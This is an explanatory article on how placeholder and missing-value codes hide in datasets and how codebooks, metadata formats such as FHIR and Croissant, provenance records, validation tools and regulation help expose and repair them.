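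*The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) reviews the few studies of how handling missing values affects fairness. In one of them, Fernando and colleagues (2021) measured the least unfairness among rows with missing values, so deleting incomplete rows may remove the fairest part of a dataset. Other work in the review weighted the rows differently to account for the gaps. This reduced the harm to fairness and slightly lowered accuracy, but it was tested on only two benchmark datasets and one artificial one. An average score can hide harm to a small group, so developers should compare each group's errors before and after a repair.

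### Matching the repair to the situation

| Situation | Repair | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| The original form or system still exists | Recover the value and record where it came from | Some groups may be easier to recover than others |
| The code can't be a real value, such as a blood pressure of 0 | Convert it to a null, add an indicator and fill with the training median | The live system must do exactly the same |
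| The column has several codes with different meanings | Keep one category or indicator for each reason | Merging "never happened" with "no record" |
| A category is missing | Give missing values their own category | Filling with the most common entry hides the gap |
| A birth date has a default day and month | Delete the day and month and keep a reliable year | A few real birthdays disappear too |
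| A gap usually means "normal" | Use a separate code outside the range, or edit the risk curve | Staff may start recording normal values |
| Somebody has already filled the gaps with the mean | Ask for the original, or convert the exact mean back to a null | Real values may equal the mean |
| Somebody has filled the gaps by outcome class | Discard the filled values and any scores based on them | Tree models that score far above linear ones |
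| A few rows have random gaps | Drop them from training | New cases will still have gaps |
| Nearly the whole column is missing | Drop the column | An indicator may still help if the pattern will last |
| The placeholder is in the label | Label the row again or leave it out of training | The remaining rows may not be typical |
| Nobody can tell real values from placeholders | Leave the column out, or use the model only where staff record data the same way | New forms, devices and sites |

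## Tracing and testing data before training

Most repairs depend on knowing what a code meant when somebody entered it. The people who run the source system usually know this and can easily write it down before they share the data.

### What the source should record

A codebook describes each column of a dataset. To expose placeholders, each entry should include the column's unit, its permitted range, every code for a missing value with the reason behind it, who or what fills in the column, and every later change. For the invented clinic with 1,200 zeros among 10,000 blood pressures, the entry might look like this:

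| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Column | systolic_bp |
| Meaning | First seated reading of the visit |
| Unit | mmHg |
| Permitted values | Whole numbers from 50 to 300 |
| Missing codes | 0: no reading on record; 999: the cuff reported an error |
| Who or what fills it | A nurse types the reading; the form opens with a 0 in the box |
| When staff skip it | Mostly in emergencies |
| Frequency of the codes | 0 in 1,200 rows; 999 in 30 rows |
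| Changes | 1 March 2025: a new form opens with an empty box. 14 June 2025: the export script starts turning blanks into 0 |
| Contact | The clinic's records office |

The permitted range has to exclude the placeholder codes. If it were "0 to 999", a range check would pass every placeholder in the column. The line about the form shows that 0 is a default, so a 0 can mean either that the nurse never took a reading or that the nurse took one and forgot to enter it. The change log shows that visits between March and June have blanks where earlier and later visits have zeros.

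A codebook can also be wrong or incomplete, like the heart disease documentation that omits the cholesterol zeros. An analyst should count the values in each column and compare them with its codebook entry. Any value that is neither in the permitted range nor a listed code needs an explanation, and so does a listed code that never appears. If the codebook gives 1,200 zeros and the file has none, somebody has probably replaced them with other values.

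### Formats that record why a value is missing

Some formats have a separate place for the reason a value is missing, so nobody has to put a code among the real values. FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records from the organization HL7, has a list of such reasons. These are some of them:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| unknown | A value should exist, but nobody knows it |
| asked-unknown | Somebody asked, but the source didn't know |
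| temp-unknown | The value may arrive later |
| not-asked | Nobody asked |
| asked-declined | The source declined to answer |
| masked | Somebody withheld the value for security or privacy |
| not-applicable | No proper value exists, such as a man's last menstrual period |
| unsupported | The source system can't hold this item |

These distinctions would have helped with the credit data described earlier, where some codes mean "not applicable" and others mean that a record is absent. HL7 warns that FHIR's "masked" code may itself breach confidentiality, since it shows that there is something to hide.

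HL7's *FHIR Extensions Pack* defines how to record why a value is missing. In FHIR's JSON files, a patient with an unknown birth date has no `birthDate` value, and the reason is stored in a companion item called `_birthDate`. A script that copies only `birthDate` into a table leaves a blank and loses the reason.

Statistical software has had similar features for decades. In SPSS, a user can declare up to three codes per column as missing, or a range of values plus one code. Stata and SAS have a general missing value and lettered ones, from .a to .z, that can record why a value is missing. All three programs leave these values out of averages, but comparisons can still go wrong. Stata ranks missing values above every number, so selecting patients older than 65 also selects everyone with no recorded age. SAS ranks them below every number, so selecting patients with blood pressure under 90 also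 selects those without a reading.

A CSV file holds only the text of each cell and has no place for these declarations. Suppose a clinic records cigarettes per day in SPSS, with -8 for "declined to answer" and -9 for "nobody asked":

| Patient | Value in SPSS | CSV that keeps the codes | CSV that blanks the codes | CSV with a column for the reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H | -8 (missing) | -8 | blank | blank, asked-declined |
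| J | -9 (missing) | -9 | blank | blank, not-asked |

SPSS's export command writes missing-value codes as ordinary numbers unless the user chooses to blank them. If the codes stay in, the next program treats -8 as a measurement. Blanking them prevents this but erases the difference between people who refused to answer and people who weren't asked. Only the extra column records both that a value is missing and why.

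Another solution is to put the declarations in a second file next to the CSV. Two open standards, CSV on the Web and Frictionless Data's Table Schema, provide a way to list the strings that stand for a missing value in this file. This works only if people keep the two files together and load them with software that reads both. Most ordinary CSV readers ignore the second file.

### Datasheets and Croissant

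A codebook covers columns, while a datasheet describes a dataset as a whole. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018 as a list of questions for dataset creators. Several of the questions could expose a placeholder:

- Is any information missing from individual records, and why?
- Does the dataset contain errors or noise?
- Did somebody observe each value directly, did people report it, or did a program infer it?
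- How did the creators clean the data and handle missing values, and did they keep the raw version?

The dataset's creators answer in free text, so a truthful answer such as "some measurements are missing" can leave out the placeholder code and the columns that contain it.

Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets. MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, maintains it, and Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML support it. According to MLCommons (2026), the web archive Common Crawl has adopted the latest version.

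MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) has no property for missing-value codes. A column's entry can include its data type, a description, its source and its links to other tables, so a program that reads the entry for a weight column learns that -999 is an integer but not that it means "missing". Other parts of the format can still help:

- A list of categories with their meanings, such as 0 for male and 1 for female, can include a code for "unknown".
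- Published statistics can reveal a code. A maximum age of 999 would be obvious.
- A checksum, a short string calculated from a file's contents, shows whether somebody has changed the file. It would show that the Kaggle copy of the Cleveland heart data isn't the original, though not what changed.
- An annotation can attach extra information to each value, such as the reason it is missing.

The specification lets dataset creators use terms from other vocabularies, so the annotation could use HL7's codes. But software that loads the data may not support those terms, and the specification leaves it to the user to interpret them.

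*A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) describes an extension of Croissant with fields for collection, labeling, known limitations, missing data and imputation. People generally fill these in by hand. For example, a command-line tool from MIT LCP, the laboratory behind the MIMIC hospital databases, has an option for the missing-data field, but the dataset's author types the text, and nothing in that step compares it with the data.

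### Records of where a value came from

Data provenance can reveal placeholders that look like real values, because it doesn't depend on the values. Croissant recommends PROV-O, a standard vocabulary from the World Wide Web Consortium for recording the source of data, the process that produced it and who was responsible. Dataset creators can attach this record to a dataset, a file, a column or a single value.

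In one example in the specification, the entry for a label column lists a program called SyntheticDataGenerator-v1.2 as the source of the labels. An entry like that would have exposed the made-up diagnoses in the genetic study described earlier, where the label column looked normal. In another example, each image label has its own record of the person who assigned it. The same method could mark which blood pressures a nurse recorded and which an imputation program filled in.

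Lineage records, which are more automatic, track which program read which tables and what it wrote. OpenLineage, an open standard for them, can link each output column to its input columns and store the column's null count, minimum and maximum at each step. If a column has 1,200 nulls before a step and none after, that step filled them. The link between the columns may only show that a transformation took place, so someone still has to read the code to find out that it replaced nulls with 0.

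The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published its Data Provenance Standards in 2024. They cover a dataset's source, its dates, how it was generated and how it may be used. These fields describe the dataset as a whole, so they can show that the data came from a form or a sensor, but not that one column holds a default value until someone changes it.

| Record | Most useful fields | Main gap |
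|---|---|---|
| Codebook | Missing codes, permitted range, form defaults, changes | Depends on what its writer knew |
| Datasheet | Missing information, errors, cleaning, raw data | Free text about the whole dataset |
| Croissant | Categories, statistics, checksum, missing-data text | No standard property for missing codes |
| PROV-O | The person or program behind a column or value | Doesn't explain what a value means |
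| OpenLineage | Null counts, minimum and maximum after each step | May not show what a transformation did |
| Data Provenance Standards | Source, dates, method of generation | No entries for individual columns |

### Whether documentation exposes placeholders

No published study seems to have measured how many more placeholders people find with a datasheet or a Croissant file than without one. The available evidence covers two narrower questions.

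Dataset creators often don't document how they handled missing values. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) compared 602 dataset papers with Croissant's fields, and people checked the results for 102 of them. Only 13% of the checked papers described how missing data was handled, and 4% described imputation, but more than 90% of all 602 papers covered uses and limitations.

The low figures don't necessarily mean poor documentation, because many of the datasets hold text, images or sound, where missing cells may not be an issue, and the count left out anything that appeared only on a dataset's web page. But someone who relies on the paper will usually find nothing about placeholders.

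NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required the responsible-AI fields for all dataset submissions in 2026. This should mean more forms are completed, though not necessarily that they are more informative. Arda and colleagues built a system that uses a language model to draft the fields from a paper, but the draft can't include a code that the paper never mentions.

The other question is whether information about the data helps a program catch faults. In Besanson's tests with automated stock orders, one checker saw only the values, while another could also use information such as each record's date and expected format:

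| Fault | Caught from the values alone | Caught with the extra information |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated price | 0% | 100% |
| Changed data format | 0% | 100% |
| Missing required field | 72% | 100% |
| Changed unit with no notice | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong but plausible value | 0% | 0% |

A placeholder within the normal range is most like the last fault, which neither checker caught. The second checker failed on units because it had no rule for them, which also shows that documentation is of limited use until somebody writes a check that uses it.

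### Checking each new batch

Companies that retrain models every day can't have a person read every column, so they use validation software. A developer defines a schema, which lists the columns a table should have and the rules for each one. The software then checks every new batch of data against those rules.

TensorFlow Data Validation, Google's open-source tool for testing data, calculates statistics for an initial dataset and proposes a schema from them. For each later batch, it recalculates the statistics and lists every departure from the schema. The developer then corrects the data or updates the schema, for example when a new category is legitimate (TensorFlow, 2018).

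Deequ, a library from Amazon, works like unit tests for code. A developer declares constraints such as "blood pressure is never null" or "state is one of these 50 values", and the library tests them on each batch of data. It can also suggest constraints from a profile of the data. *Deequ*, a short paper on the library's use in machine learning, notes that replacing missing entries with default values can shift a model's predictions.

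Both tools can compare a batch with earlier ones, which helps with placeholders that break no rule. For a column of categories, TensorFlow Data Validation can measure the largest change in any value's share:

d = max |p(v) − q(v)|, taken over all values *v*.

Here p(v) is the share of rows with the value *v* in the new batch, and q(v) is its share in the old one. Suppose 1.5% of customers were born in Alabama. After a redesign, the form preselects Alabama, the first state in the list, and Alabama's share rises to 9.5%. If no other share changed more, d is 0.08, which exceeds a limit of 0.05 and triggers an alert.

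If the share had risen only to 3.5%, d would be 0.02, too low to trigger an alert. In batches of 10,000 rows, that is an increase from 150 to 350 people, far more than chance would explain. A lower limit would catch it but would also cause more false alarms. It may be better to set a lower limit only for likely defaults, such as the first item in a list.

False alarms matter because people stop reading alerts that are usually wrong. With 300 columns, four checks per column and a false alarm rate of 0.5% per check, a team would get about six false alarms per batch. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem at Meta with a method that summarizes each batch and compares it with earlier ones, without manual tuning. On average, the method raised the share of correct alerts by a factor of 2.1.

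### What Google's checks found

Google's own validation system checks several petabytes of data a day for hundreds of product teams. In their 2019 paper, Zinkevich and colleagues reported how often its main checks raised alerts over 30 days:

| Check | Pipelines using the check | Pipelines with an alert | Alerts that later stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A column that isn't in the schema | 100% | 10% | 65% |
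| A category that isn't on the list | 45% | 6% | 66% |
| A column that has disappeared | 97% | 6% | 53% |
| Too few rows with a value | 97% | 3% | 82% |
| A number outside the permitted range | 67% | 1% | 77% |

Google counted an alert as fixed if it stopped and didn't return for two days. This criterion doesn't show whether someone corrected the data or just changed the schema.

The checks most likely to catch a placeholder were the least common. More than half of the pipelines had no list of permitted categories, and a third had no numeric ranges. An error code of -1, like the one in the outage described at the start, could pass through any pipeline that had no range check on that column. The figures include only the faults that a check caught.

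### When the schema comes from faulty data

The main weakness of these tools is that a schema proposed from faulty data treats the placeholders as valid. Fast Forward Labs' *Two approaches for data validation in ML production* (2019) describes how Deequ suggests constraints based on values it has observed. If the Adult census table is the first batch, the proposed list of employer types will include the question mark.

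Range checks can also miss placeholders in numeric columns. A rule that blood pressure can't be negative accepts every 0. If the first batch contains a -999, a program that infers rules from the data won't propose that rule at all. TensorFlow Data Validation usually doesn't propose a range for a numeric column, so the developer has to add one.

An inferred schema can raise an alarm when somebody fixes the data. In the clinic's first batch, all 10,000 rows have a number for blood pressure, so the software marks the column as required. When the clinic later corrects its export and sends blanks for the 1,200 missing readings, the check reports that 12% of the values are missing. If a developer fills the blanks with 0 to stop the alert, the original fault returns.

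Comparing new data with a longer history won't reveal placeholders that appear throughout that history. *Auto-Validate by-History* (2023) describes a method that builds its rules from a pipeline's earlier runs. It beat a variety of commercial tools in tests on 2,000 production pipelines and can work with only seven days of history. But if 12% of the values are zeros on each of those days, the method treats the zeros as normal.

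The best remedy is for the developer to write a schema with the ranges, categories and missing-value codes from the codebook before looking at the data. The software can then infer a second schema from the data, and the developer can compare the two. In the clinic's case, the codebook's range starts at 50 but the data start at 0, which reveals the placeholder. Without a codebook, the developer should search the first batch for placeholders before accepting the inferred schema.

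### Errors spread over several columns

Rules that check one column at a time miss errors that are visible only across columns. The Bank of Thailand receives about 25 million loan records a month and checks their formats, ranges and consistency across reports. *A scalable, explainable machine learning approach for granular-level credit dataset's quality assurance* (Yodpinyanee, Nimitsurachat and colleagues, 2024) describes suspicious combinations of individually valid values that these checks miss, such as a non-performing loan with a probability of default of 50% or lower, or a small firm with a credit line of 300 million baht or more.

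A placeholder can produce the same pattern as these errors, though they may have other causes. If a bank's software enters 0% when it has no estimate of a loan's probability of default, the value passes a check that it lies between 0% and 100%. A rule that also checks the loan's status would catch the 0% on a non-performing loan, where it is clearly wrong, but would miss it on a healthy loan, where it looks like a good estimate.

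Yodpinyanee and colleagues tested three outlier detectors on a sample in which 5% of the records had one of five known problems. Each detector could flag up to 10% of the records. ECOD, which scores how far a value lies toward the end of its column's range, performed best overall. The researchers applied it to random sets of columns so that it could detect unusual combinations of values. LODA found 94.8% of the loans where the pledged amount was at least twice the collateral's value. All three detectors did poorly at finding loans drawn well beyond their limit, because they ranked records with several unusual values higher.

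The test was easier than real use because the researchers removed borderline records, which left a clear gap between normal and suspicious values. Only 5% of the sample had one of the five known problems, so when a detector flagged the full 10%, at least half of the flagged records had none of them. Flagging 10% of the bank's monthly records would give analysts 2.5 million to review. The detectors also replaced blanks with neutral values, so they weren't designed to find suspicious blanks.

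The bank has also tried generating rules from templates such as "X is not null" or "if the loan is in this category, then this condition holds". The program keeps rules that fit the data reasonably well, and analysts decide which ones make sense. This found two of the five problems and many other errors. The analysts rejected most of the rules, but a rule they accept is easy to run on every future record.

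### Legal and international standards

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for the data behind high-risk AI systems. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for their purpose. Developers must also manage certain aspects of the data, including:

- where the data came from and how people collected it;
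- how the developer labeled, cleaned and combined it;
- what the developer assumes the data measure;
- any gaps or shortcomings that stand in the way of compliance, and how to address them.

The Act's annex on technical documentation mentions datasheets that describe a dataset's provenance, labeling and cleaning. The Act doesn't mention placeholder values or require a specific test for them. But a developer who treats a 0 as a blood pressure when it means "no reading" has made a false assumption about what the column measures and has overlooked a gap in the data.

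An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

ISO/IEC 5259 is a series of voluntary international standards on data quality for analytics and machine learning. Its parts cover terms, measures, management requirements, processes and governance. Under the EU's AI Act, following a standard creates a legal presumption of compliance only if it is a European harmonized standard listed in the EU's Official Journal.

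Any organization that scores its data quality should count known missing-value codes as missing from the start. Otherwise, the clinic's completeness score for blood pressure would drop from 100% to 88% when somebody correctly converts the 1,200 zeros to nulls.

### A sequence of checks

The team should test the data after every step that could add a placeholder, including its own cleaning code. The simplest test is to count the nulls and known placeholder codes before and after each step. If the clinic's system has 8,800 readings and 1,200 nulls, and the exported file has 10,000 numbers and no nulls, the export has added 1,200 placeholders.

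The last check has to cover the live system as well. *Jenga*, a paper on testing models with faulty data, describes a linear model that used people's ages. Some live records had no age, and an engineer who didn't know the details of the model wrote code that replaced the missing ages with 0. No check of the training table could have caught this, but comparing the live inputs with the training data would have shown a sudden rise in people aged 0.

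| Stage | Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry form | Allow a blank with a reason, and preselect nothing | Defaults that nobody chose | Fake values that people type |
| Export | Count nulls and codes before and after; keep reasons in their own column | Blanks that turn into 0 or 1970 | Placeholders already in the source |
| Arrival | Compare the checksum with the original's and the values with the codebook | Altered copies and undocumented codes outside the range | Placeholders within the range |
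| First batch | Search for unusually common values before accepting a schema | Frequent defaults, such as 1 January | Rare placeholders that look plausible |
| Every new batch | Check the schema and compare each value's share with earlier batches | New codes and sudden jumps | Placeholders whose share stays the same |
| Related columns | Test rules that combine two or more columns | Contradictions, such as a non-performing loan with a 0% risk of default | False values that fit the rest of the row |
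| Final training table | Repeat the counts after all joins and cleaning | Placeholders that the team's own code added | Anything that was already false and looked normal |
| Live system | Compare its inputs with the training table before the first prediction | Different codes or ways of filling gaps | Faults that both sets of data share |
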